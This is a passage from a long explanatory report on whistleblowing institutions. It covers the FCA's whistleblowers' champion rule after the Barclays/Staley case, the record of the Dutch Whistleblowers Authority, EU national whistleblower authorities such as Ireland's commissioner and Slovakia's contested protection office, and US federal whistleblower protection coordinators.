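Barclays had to have a whistleblowers' champion, an independent overseer, throughout that summer, but the FCA's notice records no action by one. On 5 July, six days before he resumed the search, the whistleblowing team sent Staley the "Whistleblowers' Champion Monthly Report" for June. It listed the two letters as linked cases about an employee's past behaviour. Staley was the chief executive and a subject of one of the complaints in the report.

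The champion presumably received the same report, but it would have been little help because its description, as the FCA summarised it, covered the new executive's alleged behaviour and did not mention Staley. Later reports could not have mentioned the search either, because they came from the whistleblowing team, and Staley had not told the team that he was resuming it. A champion who reads monthly summaries sees only what compliance staff know, usually weeks later, and the second search lasted 25 days.

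There was an earlier opportunity to intervene, however, on 23 June, when the board heard that an anonymous letter had named its chief executive. If Barclays had followed the FCA's expectation and chosen a non-executive director, the champion was a member of that board. Without handling the concern, the champion could have asked the chairman to bar Staley from any part in the case and told the security department to take no instructions from him about it. This required only a rule that a complaint against the chief executive goes to the champion at once, which the FCA's rule does not specify.

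The security department was the other weak point. According to Hamblin, the whistleblowing team had told the head of security not to look for the author again without express approval from the compliance department. When Staley said he had clearance, a phone call to compliance would have shown that he did not. A safeguard that depends on an employee challenging the chief executive's word is fragile, so a bank should require written permission from the champion before anyone traces an anonymous author. After a review by the law firm Clifford Chance, Barclays changed how it oversees its security department. The search failed because the author had posted a paper letter and the footage was out of reach, but in a small specialist team, the content of a letter might be enough to identify its author.

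Regulators could punish Staley because the Senior Managers Regime made him personally accountable as chief executive, and the champion rule played no part. The case probably made other chief executives more careful, though nobody has measured that. Such cases are uncommon. In 2025/26, fewer than 1% of the FCA's new enforcement matters were solely against individuals, according to Mondaq's *FCA* (2026). That figure understates how often individuals face investigation, since the FCA's 127 open operations involved 218 people, many of them presumably alongside their firms.

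New York later issued whistleblowing guidance to all the institutions it regulates. Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019) lists the guidance's ten elements, which include protecting anonymity and having procedures for conflicts of interest. These two elements address what went wrong at Barclays more directly than the requirement to have a champion does.

### The FCA's review and recent figures

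In November 2018, six months after fining Staley, the FCA published *Retail and Wholesale Banking*, a review of how retail banks and some wholesale banks had applied the rules. The review was favourable about champions. Every firm had appointed someone suitably senior and independent, and most champions understood the job. One champion had contacted whistleblowers to ask whether they had suffered for speaking up. Another bank checked whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation, which could catch a poor appraisal or a missed promotion long after the case had closed.

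The FCA was less satisfied with the systems the champions were overseeing. Many firms had not fully implemented the rules. Most needed to document their investigations better and train staff in more detail, and some wrongly told employees that they had to report internally before going to the FCA. Some were only then preparing their first annual report to the board, two years after the rules took effect. Champions oversee that report and should have noticed it was missing, so the FCA's praise for them seems generous. The review covered policies, annual reports, training and the champion's role, and the FCA did not list interviews with whistleblowers among its methods. It has marked the review as historical since August 2025.

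More recent figures cover concerns taken to the FCA, not those raised with employers. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) lists 1,375 whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, up 22% on the year before. The regulator took direct action in 42% of the cases it closed, mostly by making inquiries with firms. About two thirds of whistleblowers gave their contact details.

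The total is close to the 1,340 that the FCA recorded in 2014/15, before the champion rule existed. Better internal channels may have kept numbers down, or the rule may have made little difference. The figures don't show which, because they count reports from every kind of firm and the FCA's remit has changed since then. The content of the reports is more suggestive. Between January and March 2026, the conduct of leaders and senior managers was the second most common subject, with 173 of 906 allegations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Preparing for the FCA's non-financial misconduct rules* (2026). Staff may be reluctant to raise such concerns inside the firm. In the next quarter, about 6.3% of 333 reports (roughly 21) included complaints about firms' own whistleblowing systems, according to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026).

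The champion rule has barely changed, and its current provisions date from 2016 and 2018. In April 2026 the FCA began reforming the Senior Managers Regime with measures to reduce paperwork. A later phase may change which senior roles the regime covers if the necessary legislation passes. Akin reports that the government is also consulting on broader protection for whistleblowers and new duties for employers.

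The FCA is the main alternative to a bank's own system for an employee whose concern is about the chief executive, but it has had trouble following its own policy. Personnel Today reported that the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, had forwarded emails from a whistleblower without removing the person's name. A review by the FCA's senior independent director found that Alder "did not follow the policy to the letter". The FCA has since set the terms of a separate review into its dealings with a whistleblower who died by suicide, according to Law360's *FCA Sets Scope Of Review Into Its Treatment Of Whistleblower*.

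## The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority

The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority (Huis voor Klokkenluiders, or "House for Whistleblowers") is a single national office for workers in nearly every sector, whereas English guardians, US concerns programs and whistleblowers' champions each serve one industry. The Authority opened on 1 July 2016 and advises people who suspect wrongdoing at work. It can also investigate the wrongdoing itself and how an employer treated the person who reported it.

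In *The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority in an international perspective*, a study the Authority commissioned, Loyens and Vandekerckhove (2018) compared it with agencies in ten other countries. They found no other government-funded body that combined advice, psychological support, both kinds of investigation and prevention work for public and private employers.

Its advisers and its investigators have very different records. The latest figures come from Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its annual report:

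| Year | Requests for advice | Requests for an investigation | Investigations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 369 | 28 | 3 |
| 2024 | 467 | 28 | 2 |
| 2025 | 697 | 93 | 1 |

### Two departments with a wall between them

A group of members of parliament wrote the law that created the Authority. The law aimed to protect people who report wrongdoing and to help put the wrongdoing right. According to the official evaluation, *Evaluatie Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders* (van Mil, Reijerman and colleagues, 2020), the law separates advice from investigation so that conversations with advisers stay confidential and investigations stay independent.

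Each department has its own staff, and every board member except the chair belongs to one department or the other. Nobody who has advised on a suspected wrongdoing may help to investigate it. Staff may not reveal who has asked for advice or an investigation without that person's consent. The one exception to this separation is that investigators may start an inquiry into wrongdoing based on one or more requests for advice.

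Suppose the nurse with the thinly staffed night shifts worked in a Dutch hospital. She could call without giving her name, as 17% of callers did in 2025, but she would have to give it to get continuing advice. Over several conversations, an adviser would work out whether her concern met the legal definition of suspected wrongdoing, which requires a threat to the public interest, such as a danger to people's safety. The adviser would explain the risks, find the right person to receive her report and help her write the letter, but could not represent her in court. She could stop at any time.

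Asking the Authority for advice does not formally count as reporting, although some Dutch judges have treated the first contact as the moment of reporting. The nurse therefore needs to tell her hospital in a way she can prove later. Van Mil and colleagues found five published judgments in which employees relied on the legal ban on detriment. The employees lost all five cases, and in two of them the employee had not reported in the proper way. An adviser who sees the case early can prevent that mistake.

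If the hospital ignored her, the Authority would probably refer her to the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate, one of eight other bodies that the law names as competent authorities, or official recipients of workers' reports. The Authority's investigators take on wrongdoing only when no other body is responsible for it. But if the hospital punished her for reporting, only the Authority could investigate that, and she would have to file a separate request with its investigators.

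The investigators can call for information, question the employer, hear witnesses and ask the police for help. They then write a report, which may include recommendations. If the report supports the nurse and the hospital still refuses to put things right, she has to go to court, which van Mil and colleagues describe as a drastic and expensive step. The report might help persuade a judge, but it would not by itself get her job back.

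### A bad start

The Authority began as a merger of an advice centre for whistleblowers, a board that investigated government integrity and an office that promoted integrity in the public sector. In 2016 it received 531 requests for advice, twice as many as expected, including some inherited from the advice centre. When Loyens and Vandekerckhove studied it, the Authority had five advisers and, in a separate department, four investigators.

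Van Mil and colleagues describe large backlogs, disordered administration and poor cooperation between departments. An outside reviewer named Ruys called for a "restart" in the title of a report delivered on 14 December 2017. The five board members left around the turn of the year, and an interim board took over. A new chair, Wilbert Tomesen, arrived in July 2018, and two more members completed a smaller board in March 2019. The staff grew that year from 17.6 to 24.6 full-time equivalents.

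The trouble was worst for people who wanted an investigation. The Authority received 12 requests in the second half of 2016 and 19 in 2017. It published its first investigation report, on the dumping of soil, on 1 May 2019, almost three years after it opened. By June 2020 it had published four investigations into employers' treatment of people who reported wrongdoing, and in two of them it found that the employer had acted wrongly. At least 49 workers had asked for such an investigation, and some were still waiting for a result.

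The Authority continued to give advice throughout, though requests fell to 331 in 2019. Van Mil and colleagues surveyed people who had reported or considered reporting, and found them more satisfied with the advisers than with the investigators. Their main complaint about the advisers was slowness. Only 11 people answered the questions about advice, so the survey is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the counts.

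The evaluators declined to draw firm conclusions about the law. The Authority had carried it out so badly at first that the evaluators could not tell whether the law or its execution was at fault, and the new board had not been in place long enough for them to assess its work. Nobody had measured detriment to whistleblowers or unresolved wrongdoing before 2016 either. The evaluators therefore recommended that the government collect better data before the next evaluation.

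### What the reviews led to

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which brought an EU directive into Dutch law, replaced the 2016 arrangements on 18 February 2023. It fixed several weaknesses the two studies had identified, and separate schemes dealt with others.

| Weakness | Identified by | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters had to prove that they suffered detriment because of their report | Loyens and Vandekerckhove; experts interviewed by van Mil and colleagues | Employers have had to prove the opposite since 2023 |
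| Reporters normally had to go to their employer first | Loyens and Vandekerckhove | They may go straight to a competent authority |
| The law did not define "public interest" clearly | Loyens and Vandekerckhove | The government added criteria, which are still disputed |
| Mediation was not a formal task of the Authority | Loyens and Vandekerckhove | Free mediation is available, but hardly anyone uses it |
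| Reporters needed better psychological and legal support | van Mil and colleagues | Free schemes started in 2022 and 2024 |
| A finding in the reporter's favour brought no remedy by itself | van Mil and colleagues | Reporters still have to go to court |

The change in the burden of proof matters most to employees who have been dismissed. Previously, they had to show that the dismissal was retaliation, even though the employer held most of the evidence. In February 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that the employer must now show that the detriment was unrelated to the report.

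In 2018 the Dutch market regulators had jointly warned that the duty to report internally first could keep important tips from reaching them in time. Direct reporting removed that obstacle. The 2023 Act also voided confidentiality clauses that stop workers from reporting wrongdoing. Advisers had told van Mil and colleagues that more and more employers were using such clauses, sometimes in return for what amounted to hush money.

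### The advisers' record

In 2025, 697 people asked the Authority for advice, 49% more than in 2024. The Authority aims to contact people within five days, but by the end of the summer the wait had reached six weeks. By the end of the year it had cut the average wait to three weeks, which may still be too long for someone with a disciplinary hearing the following week.

Most requests do not lead to a whistleblowing case. Of the 686 requests that advisers closed in 2025, 28% came from people with no working relationship to the organisation, such as patients or pupils. Another 15% were about individual employment disputes, and in 18% the adviser lost contact with the person. The Authority recognised 41 whistleblowing cases that year, 26 from new requests and 15 from requests made earlier.

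It also closed 41 whistleblowing cases. In 36.5% the problem was at least partly resolved, and in another 36.5% the advisers could do nothing more. In 5% the reporter gave up because of the strain, and in the rest the reporter broke off contact without giving a reason. A success rate of about one in three is respectable for an office that cannot issue orders, especially since many of its clients have already failed to get an answer from their employer. But nobody outside the Authority checks which cases count as resolved, and "partly" could cover a wide range of outcomes.

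In one case from the annual report, an employee told a school that it was not following fire safety rules in its chemistry laboratory, and the school did nothing. The employee asked the Authority for advice, and the Authority contacted the school. The school then enforced the rules, with no need for a formal investigation or court case.

In harder disputes, the Authority can arrange talks between the employer and the reporter. It handled only five such cases in 2025 and closed one. According to Huis voor Klokkenluiders, these talks often produce a better severance agreement, an explanation of what the employer did about the concern, or a promise to address it after all. Of these outcomes, only the promise to address the concern is likely to improve safety.

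### Where "nine in ten" comes from

The Authority's chair, Cornelis van der Werf, told the Dutch senate in March 2026 that nine in ten whistleblowers report some form of detriment by their employer. The annual report's foreword applies the figure to everyone who asks for advice, which would mean more than 600 people in 2025. According to the chapter on advice, however, the figure is based on the 41 whistleblowing cases closed that year, in 88% of which, or about 36, the whistleblower reported detriment. About ten of the 41 whistleblowers had lost their jobs.

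These people had also come to the Authority for help, and employees whose managers thanked them and solved the problem had little reason to call. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Dutch employers punish people who report wrongdoing, but it does show that most people whose cases are recognised have already been harmed or soon will be. The rate has hardly changed in a decade: the advice centre that preceded the Authority reported 85% in 2015. A stricter law may have protected people who never needed to call, but it has not made the Authority's clients visibly safer.

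### Lawyers, counselling and mediation

The advisers also decide who gets access to two free support schemes. Since September 2022 they have been able to refer reporters, people who assist them and others affected to Victim Support Netherlands for counselling. Since February 2024 they have also been able to refer reporters for a lawyer or a mediator, regardless of income. In 2025 they made 38 referrals for legal help or mediation and 14 for psychological support, some of it through two small pilots that the Authority pays for itself.

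The research firm Kwink Groep evaluated both schemes in 2026. The interior minister, P.E. Heerma, presented the results to parliament on 28 August in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026). Whistleblowers who had used the schemes valued them and said the schemes helped them carry on. They got counselling without waiting, and the lawyers strengthened their position against their employers.

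Some reporters needed more intensive psychological treatment than Victim Support offers, and Kwink recommended adding it. Others had hoped that their lawyer would pursue the wrongdoing itself, but the scheme covers only the legal consequences of reporting it. Kwink also found that few people knew about the schemes and that lawyers criticized the fees. It could not measure the effect of mediation because almost nobody had tried it. The Authority plans to promote mediation more actively, but by the time a reporter qualifies for help, the relationship with the employer may be too damaged to repair.

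The legal scheme runs until February 2028 and the counselling until September 2027. Heerma promised to tell parliament in spring 2027 how the support will work in the long term. That is only a few months before the counselling is due to end, and some whistleblowing cases last for years.

### The investigators' record

Requests for an investigation more than tripled in 2025, from 28 to 93. The investigators assessed 43 requests, from 35 people, and accepted none. Some came from people with no working relationship with the organisation, some concerned private disputes, and some concerned bodies that the law exempts, such as the intelligence services and the courts. In other cases the investigators thought an inquiry would be impossible or disproportionate. Another 50 requests were still waiting at the end of the year.

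The Authority's investigators first check each request against the legal criteria, using documents the reporter supplies. They don't contact the employer at this stage, because doing so could needlessly expose a reporter whose request then fails. They completed one investigation in 2025, a shortened inquiry into a government ministry's use of seconded workers. They concluded that the arrangement broke the rules on equal treatment for workers whom one organisation supplies to another, and the Authority published the result late that year.

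The Authority's annual report does not mention any change at the ministry or any payment to the workers. The investigators established that someone had broken the rules, and their finding was against a part of the government that funds them. An adviser could not have made such a finding. Whether it helped anyone depended on the ministry. The school's laboratory became safer after a much smaller intervention, though a school caught ignoring fire rules is easier to persuade than a ministry that has to rewrite its contracts.

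Four other investigations, all begun in late 2024, were still running. Some delay is deliberate, because many people who ask for an inquiry into their treatment are also in court, and the investigators often wait for the judgment if they expect it soon. This avoids duplication, but it means the Authority often does not use the one power that no other competent authority has. Now that the burden of proof has changed, a dismissed worker with a free lawyer may also do better in court than with an investigator whose report is not binding.

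Of the 93 requests, 58 concerned wrongdoing and only 29 concerned detriment to the whistleblower, although the Authority had expected most to concern detriment because nobody else investigates it. Many people evidently want the Authority to prove that they were right, but in most cases the law requires it to leave that to an inspectorate. The number of refusals therefore reflects the narrow job that parliament gave the investigators as well as their slow work.

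### A ban without a penalty

The 2023 Act contains articles that would also let the Authority supervise employers and penalise those who break the rules, but they have not taken effect because the government has yet to write the detailed regulations. In a letter of 10 July 2025, the minister at the time set out a plan to limit the Authority's enforcement to the duty to have a reporting procedure, the duty of larger organisations to inform staff about it, and the protection of reporters' identities. The minister put penalties for detriment on hold.

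The first of those powers would be useful because 10% of large Dutch companies still had no whistleblowing procedure in 2024, although the law requires one, according to a committee that monitors corporate governance. But the Authority considers a penalty for detriment necessary to complete the system, and Transparency International's Dutch branch agrees. In *The State of the Whistleblower Protection Act in the Netherlands*, which the branch published in May, Rooijendijk (2026) points out that a Dutch court can punish someone who knowingly makes a false report, while an employer who retaliates faces no equivalent sanction. She argues that the EU directive requires one.

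Her paper makes three other main criticisms. The first concerns the public interest test. The government tried to clarify it by requiring that wrongdoing be structural, part of a pattern, serious, or broad in scope, but someone deciding whether to report cannot easily tell whether a judge will agree that their concern qualifies. A nursing home employee who suspected a killing lost at first because the judge saw no pattern. In October 2024 an appeal court ruled that the home had wrongly dismissed the employee, because even a single suspected killing is a matter of public interest.

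Rooijendijk also cites the 41 recognised cases out of 697 requests as evidence that too few people qualify for protection. But 15 of the 41 came from requests made in earlier years, and many of the people who did not qualify had no working relationship. The nursing home case is better evidence for her view.

She also objects that Dutch law offers neither full compensation nor a return to the old job. Loyens and Vandekerckhove did list reinstatement among the remedies in general labour law, so the problem may lie partly in what courts grant. Her last criticism is that employers still do not have to accept anonymous reports. Parliament had voted to require this, but the government withdrew its draft rules after employers' associations complained about the administrative burden. It has promised to return to the subject in a bill scheduled for 2026. In a study by the Dutch branch, 90% of 70 companies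 already accepted anonymous reports, which makes the complaint hard to believe, at least for companies like those.

The case for penalties is strong, but they would not fix the Authority's limited capacity to investigate. It completes between one and three investigations a year, and it would have to establish that detriment occurred before it could fine an employer. Employers might also speak less freely to an adviser whose colleagues can fine them, which could weaken the informal approach that worked at the school. The Authority would need more investigators and a stricter separation between advice and enforcement before it could use the power well. The government plans to start a full evaluation of the 2023 Act at the end of 2026.

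## National whistleblower authorities in other EU states

Every EU member state must name at least one authority outside the workplace to which workers can report wrongdoing. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority takes reports, gives advice and investigates. Other governments have given some of these roles to an ombudsman, an anti-corruption agency, a ministry or, in Slovakia, a separate office that can block a dismissal.

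### What the directive requires

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets common rules that let workers go straight to an outside authority without telling their employer. States must still encourage workers to report internally first if the employer can deal with the problem and the workers see no risk of retaliation.

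The authority has seven days to acknowledge a report, unless the worker asks it not to. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it then has three months to follow up, or six in justified cases, and must tell the worker the final outcome of any investigation. If it has no power over the problem, it must pass the report securely to a body that does and tell the worker. It must accept reports in writing and by phone, and meet the worker in person on request. States must also make sure workers can get free, independent advice and help against retaliation, but a different body may provide these.

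The directive requires "independent and autonomous" reporting channels. A channel qualifies if it keeps reports complete and confidential, prevents unauthorised staff from accessing them and stores the information so that investigators can use it later. The test does not cover who appoints the authority's head, how long the head serves or who can remove them, so a government ministry can run a channel that passes.

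Many states were late in carrying out the directive. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Czechia and Germany. Germany's fine was €34 million. The European Commission had reported in July 2024 that every state had put the main provisions into national law, but it criticised some laws' coverage of breaches, conditions for protection and safeguards against retaliation. The Commission compared statutes with the directive, so its report gives little evidence of whether workers who use these offices are any safer.

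### Ireland's forwarding office

Ireland gave the task to its Ombudsman, who already handled complaints about public services. The Ombudsman, Ger Deering, has also been the Protected Disclosures Commissioner since January 2023. France also uses an existing ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, who directs people to the right authority and can certify that someone meets the legal definition of a whistleblower.

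Suppose the nurse with the thinly staffed night shifts worked in an Irish hospital. She could report to her employer, a government minister or a "prescribed person" such as HIQA, which inspects health services. If she did not know whom to choose, she could send her report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, whose staff would pass it to the organisation best placed to act. The commissioner deals with a report himself only if no suitable organisation exists. In 2024 his office sent on 247 of the 262 reports it received and handled nine itself, according to OPDC's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2024*.

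The commissioner does not screen reports, hear appeals or check what happens after he has passed a report on, as Whistleblowing Monitor's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2024* points out. Passing reports on helps a worker who is unsure where to go. It does much less for the nurse, whose manager heard her and changed nothing. If HIQA also did nothing, the commissioner could not make it act.

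Reports to the office rose from 262 in 2024 to 411 in 2025, according to OPDC's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2025*. Deering attributed the rise partly to general complaints, requests for help and personal disputes. Few reports came from the private sector, although that number also rose. Deering again criticised the legal time limits for dealing with reports as "unrealistic and unhelpful", both for the people reporting and for the bodies that must respond. His complaint deserves some weight because the office handles almost no cases itself and so has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

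### Anti-corruption agencies and ministries

By 1 March each year, employers covered by Slovenia's whistleblower law must tell the country's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije) how many reports they received, how many were anonymous, how many were justified and how many cases of retaliation they dealt with. For 2025, 2,534 employers sent figures, more than in earlier years, according to the commission's *Skupno letno poročilo ZZPri 2025*. Employers judge for themselves which reports were justified, and a company may have no reports because it has no problems or because its employees are afraid to speak up. Even so, yearly counts in the same format let an outsider spot a large employer that never receives a report.

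Italy's anti-corruption authority has a more direct role, since it receives workers' reports and can fine employers who retaliate. But an agency like this specializes in bribery and rigged contracts, so a nurse worried about staffing might not think of reporting to it.

Czechia made its Ministry of Justice the central authority for protecting whistleblowers. Germany put its main federal reporting office inside the Federal Office of Justice, an agency under the justice ministry, but requires it to work separately from the rest of the agency. These arrangements avoid the cost of a new institution, but a civil servant who suspects a minister of wrongdoing has to report to another part of the same government.

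The Czech Ministry of Justice's report for 2025, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Ministerstva spravedlnosti na úseku ochrany oznamovatelů* (2026), cites a survey in which 19% of respondents would take a suspicion to their boss and only 9% to an outside body such as the police or the competition authority. The 9% figure covers outside bodies in general, so we can't tell from it whether people avoid the ministry in particular. The report also notes that Czech has no settled word for a whistleblower and that some common ones are close to "snitch". Lawmakers chose the neutral term *oznamovatel* (someone who reports).

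### Slovakia's power to block a dismissal

Slovakia created a separate Whistleblower Protection Office, whose head serves a seven-year term. A worker who reports a crime or a serious administrative offence can receive protected status from the prosecutor or the authority handling the case. While the protection lasts, the employer needs the office's consent to dismiss the worker or take other employment measures the worker has not agreed to.

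In most countries a dismissed whistleblower has to go to court and may wait years for a ruling without a salary. In Slovakia the employer has to make its case to an office outside its control before penalizing the worker. Millstone's Executive Review Board also checked discipline in advance, but its members worked for the company.

Workers can also ask the office to suspend a retaliatory measure. The office can fine an employer up to €100,000 and an individual up to €6,000, or €12,000 for repeated violations within two years, according to the Whistleblower Protection Office's *I'm facing retaliation*.

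Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office received 335 submissions in 2025. *Úrad na ochranu oznamovateľov prijal vlani 335 podnetov, predstavil vybrané prípady* (24hod.sk, 2026) describes some of the cases it presented in June 2026. In one, Mária Koránová, the chief economist of the state ambulance service in Košice, suffered retaliation after she pointed out illegal conduct. Courts repeatedly ruled in her favour, but for more than three years her employer paid her wages without letting her return to work. She got her job back only after the office alerted the health minister and he intervened. The office says other state institutions also prefer to pay whistleblowers to stay away. Their managers spend public money, so the cost may not deter them.

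In another case, an employee of Bratislava's regional public health authority reported that officials had not properly documented hygiene breaches and dangerous pathogens found during an inspection of a university hospital, and that the hospital had faced no penalty. The inspection followed a complaint from the mother of a young cancer patient who died there. The whistleblower office passed the employee's report to the health ministry. The office's head, Zuzana Dlugošová, said that the state's response focused on instructing staff and that nobody was held personally responsible. The office also filed a criminal complaint, which investigators were still examining in June.

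The office's strongest powers protect whistleblowers. It depended on a ministry and the police to get the hospital cleaned up, much as an English guardian depends on a chief nurse. The office also says some criminal investigations into whistleblowers' reports have made little progress since 2022.

### The attempt to replace the office

On 22 November 2025 the Slovak government approved a bill to abolish the office on 1 January 2026. A new office would take over its work and the justice ministry's job of compensating victims of crime. The terms of Dlugošová and her deputy would end immediately. The speaker of parliament would appoint an interim head to serve until parliament elected a permanent one. These details come from the Constitutional Court's later order, *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-48* (2025).

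The bill also made protection less secure. Prosecutors and other authorities would have to keep checking whether a protected worker's report still met the legal test and had been made in good faith. They would also have to check when an employer sent them relevant information, and withdraw protection if the report failed. The European Commission objected that this could affect people who already had protection and that they could not challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Radio Svoboda's *Єврокомісія почала розслідування щодо Словаччини через ліквідацію офісу захисту викривачів*.

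The government argued that it had to act urgently to prevent further harm to crime victims and whistleblowers. Opposition members of parliament replied that it had cited no cases and that the new office would do nearly the same work. They believed the real aim was to remove Dlugošová because her office's work affected members of the government. Her office was in proceedings against the interior ministry at the time. More than 100 lawyers later made a similar argument to the court, calling the change a purposeful "restart" of the institution, according to SITA's *Pre zámer zrušenia úradu pre oznamovateľov sa právnici obrátili na ústavný súd*.

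The government had a reasonable point about protection. Workers receive it before anyone has proved their report, so an employer with evidence that a report was a lie should be able to present it. But a fair review would require new evidence and allow an appeal to a court. The opposition said the bill did not require new facts, and the Commission said it did not allow an appeal. Parliament could also have added a review without replacing the office or its head.

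The bill moved quickly. On 25 November parliament voted at 11.04 pm to end the debate, with dozens of members still waiting to speak, and 14 minutes later agreed to fast-track the bill. It passed the bill on 9 December. President Peter Pellegrini sent it back on 11 December and asked parliament to reject all of it, but parliament passed it again the next day.

The country's ombudsman, Róbert Dobrovodský, then urged the Constitutional Court to suspend the law, warning of irreversible effects, especially on whistleblowers' freedom of expression (Verejný ochranca práv, *Odporúčam Ústavnému súdu SR pozastaviť účinnosť zákona o ochrane oznamovateľov*, 2025). On 17 December, according to the prosecutor-general's office (Generálna prokuratúra SR), the court agreed to hear the full challenge from 63 members of parliament and suspended the law.

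The court acted before the law had appeared in the official gazette. It explained that a law abolishing an institution takes full effect at once, so a judgment months later may come too late to save the institution. Earlier in 2025 the court had declined to suspend new rules on removing the heads of two other state bodies, partly because those rules had already had their effect. The challengers also warned that the whistleblowers' confidential files would pass immediately to an interim head chosen by a politician. A later ruling could have reinstated Dlugošová, but it could not have undone the disclosure of those files.

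The office carried on unchanged. On 30 January 2026 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Slovakia, which can end with a fine from the EU's court. ČT24's *EK zahájila řízení s Bratislavou kvůli zrušení úřadu pro ochranu whistleblowerů* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the directive requires states to set up autonomous and independent authorities. This goes further than the directive's own test for a reporting channel, which mostly concerns how staff handle information. In February the prosecutor-general, Maroš Žilinka, also asked the Constitutional Court to declare the law unconstitutional, according to TASR's *Zilinka*.

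Parliament repealed the law on 17 March through an amendment to a bill on the criminal code. According to Teraz.sk's *ÚOO* (2026), the governing parties agreed partly because delay from the court challenge put EU recovery plan payments at risk. The Commission closed its case in July, saying it no longer had concerns about a breach of the directive or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Teraz.sk, *EK ukončila konanie proti SR po zrušení zmien v ochrane oznamovateľov*, 2026). Because the repeal came before the Constitutional Court had ruled on the law itself, and the Commission's case never reached the EU's court, no judge has decided whether the directive stops a government from removing the head of such an office by replacing the office.

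The pressure continued after the repeal. In June Dlugošová filed a criminal complaint alleging that somebody had loosened the wheels of her car, according to HNonline.sk's *Dlugošová podala trestné oznámenie. Predsedníčke Úradu na ochranu oznamovateľov mali uvoľniť kolesá* (2026).

On 12 October Slovakia's interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, said he had asked the prosecutor-general's office to withdraw protection from a group of suspended police officers as soon as possible. He argued that the case they had reported was invented and now closed, and that they had sought protection a week before an election because they expected the next government to suspend them. The whistleblower protection office answered that protection does not end automatically when a case closes without proof of a crime, but continues for three more years, according to 24hod.sk's *Ochrana oznamovateľa sa nemôže odobrať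 nezákonne, reaguje úrad na vyjadrenia Šutaja Eštoka* (2026). Under the repealed law, prosecutors might have had to reconsider the officers' protection at the ministry's request.

Dlugošová was still in office on 18 November, when she received a civic courage award for her campaign to save the institution (Teraz.sk's *Ocenenie Biela vrana za občiansku odvahu získali štyri príbehy* (2026)).

### What the caseloads can show

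Ireland and Slovakia each have about five and a half million people, so their offices are easier to compare. In 2025 the Irish commissioner's office, which mostly forwards what it receives, received 411 reports. The Slovak office, which can block dismissals and fine employers, received 335 submissions. The Dutch Authority, which serves a population more than three times as large, received 697 requests for advice.

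The comparison shows only that an office can attract reports without strong powers. It does not show that strong powers deter people from reporting, because the three offices count different things and the Irish total includes many general complaints. Slovak workers also need protected status, granted by a prosecutor or another authority, before the office's strongest power applies to them.

How easy an authority is to approach seems to matter more. Far more people ask the Dutch Authority for advice, which commits them to nothing, than for an investigation. But many who ask for advice never had a case to investigate, so this is weak evidence too.

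Having a reporting channel isn't enough to get staff to report concerns. Staff of 27 central government bodies in Slovakia made only 40 internal reports in four years, according to 24hod.sk's *Zamestnanci hlásia málo nezákonnej činnosti* (2026), or about one per body every two years and eight months. The country's whistleblower protection office says the low number may depend on whether staff understand and trust the system. It has tried to improve both with a free online course, which almost 1,900 people completed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with just over 1,000 in all of 2025. If the course works, internal reports should rise over the next few years, especially in bodies where more staff have taken it.

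The largest gap is in information about results. The Dutch Authority publishes the share of its whistleblowing cases in which the problem was partly or fully resolved. The Irish commissioner's involvement ends when he passes a report on, so his totals cannot show how many reported problems were fixed. The Slovak office can describe what happened to an economist's job and a hospital's hygiene inspection, but two cases out of 335 submissions are too few to give a success rate.

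## Whistleblower coordinators and ombuds offices in the US federal government

US law requires most federal agencies to have a whistleblower protection coordinator, who works for the agency's inspector general, an official who audits and investigates the agency from within. The coordinator can only tell employees what protection they have and where to take a concern, and cannot block a dismissal as Slovakia's whistleblower office can.

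### A coordinator who may not take sides

Congress created the role in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* and called it the Whistleblower Protection Ombudsman. Many federal employees did not know their rights. In a 2010 survey, only 55% agreed that their agency had taught them what those rights would be if they disclosed wrongdoing, according to POGO's *Watchdogs and Whistleblowers*. (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a group that monitors the federal government.)

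The 2012 provision lapsed in November 2017 after five years. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Whistleblower Protection Extension Act of 2017* (2018) proposed making the role permanent, renaming it and adding duties. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would cost less than $500,000 a year across all 72 inspectors general's offices, partly because it expected much of the work to continue anyway. The Whistleblower Protection Coordination Act, enacted on 25 June 2018 and listed in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General Act of 1978* (2020), made these changes.

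The current provision is in Title 5 of the U.S. Code (*Government Organization and Employees*). The coordinator must teach employees that retaliation is illegal. The coordinator must also tell anyone who has disclosed wrongdoing, or is considering it, who can review a reprisal claim, roughly how long cases take, whether alternatives such as mediation are available, and what relief is possible. The coordinator has direct access to the inspector general and helps the inspector general's office handle disclosures promptly, but "shall not act as a legal representative, agent, or advocate of the employee".

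Congress did not explain this ban. A U.S. Senate committee report on the 2012 bill only repeats it, and describes the ombudsman as an "intermediary" who could recommend ways to resolve a problem before the agency retaliated. The most likely reason is that the coordinator works in an inspector general's office, which may have to investigate the employee's allegations. Congress set up these offices as "independent and objective units", and an advocate on staff would make their investigations look one-sided. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority handles this conflict by putting its advisers and investigators in separate departments. Congress instead provided no advocate, so an employee who wants one has to find a lawyer, a union or a campaign group.

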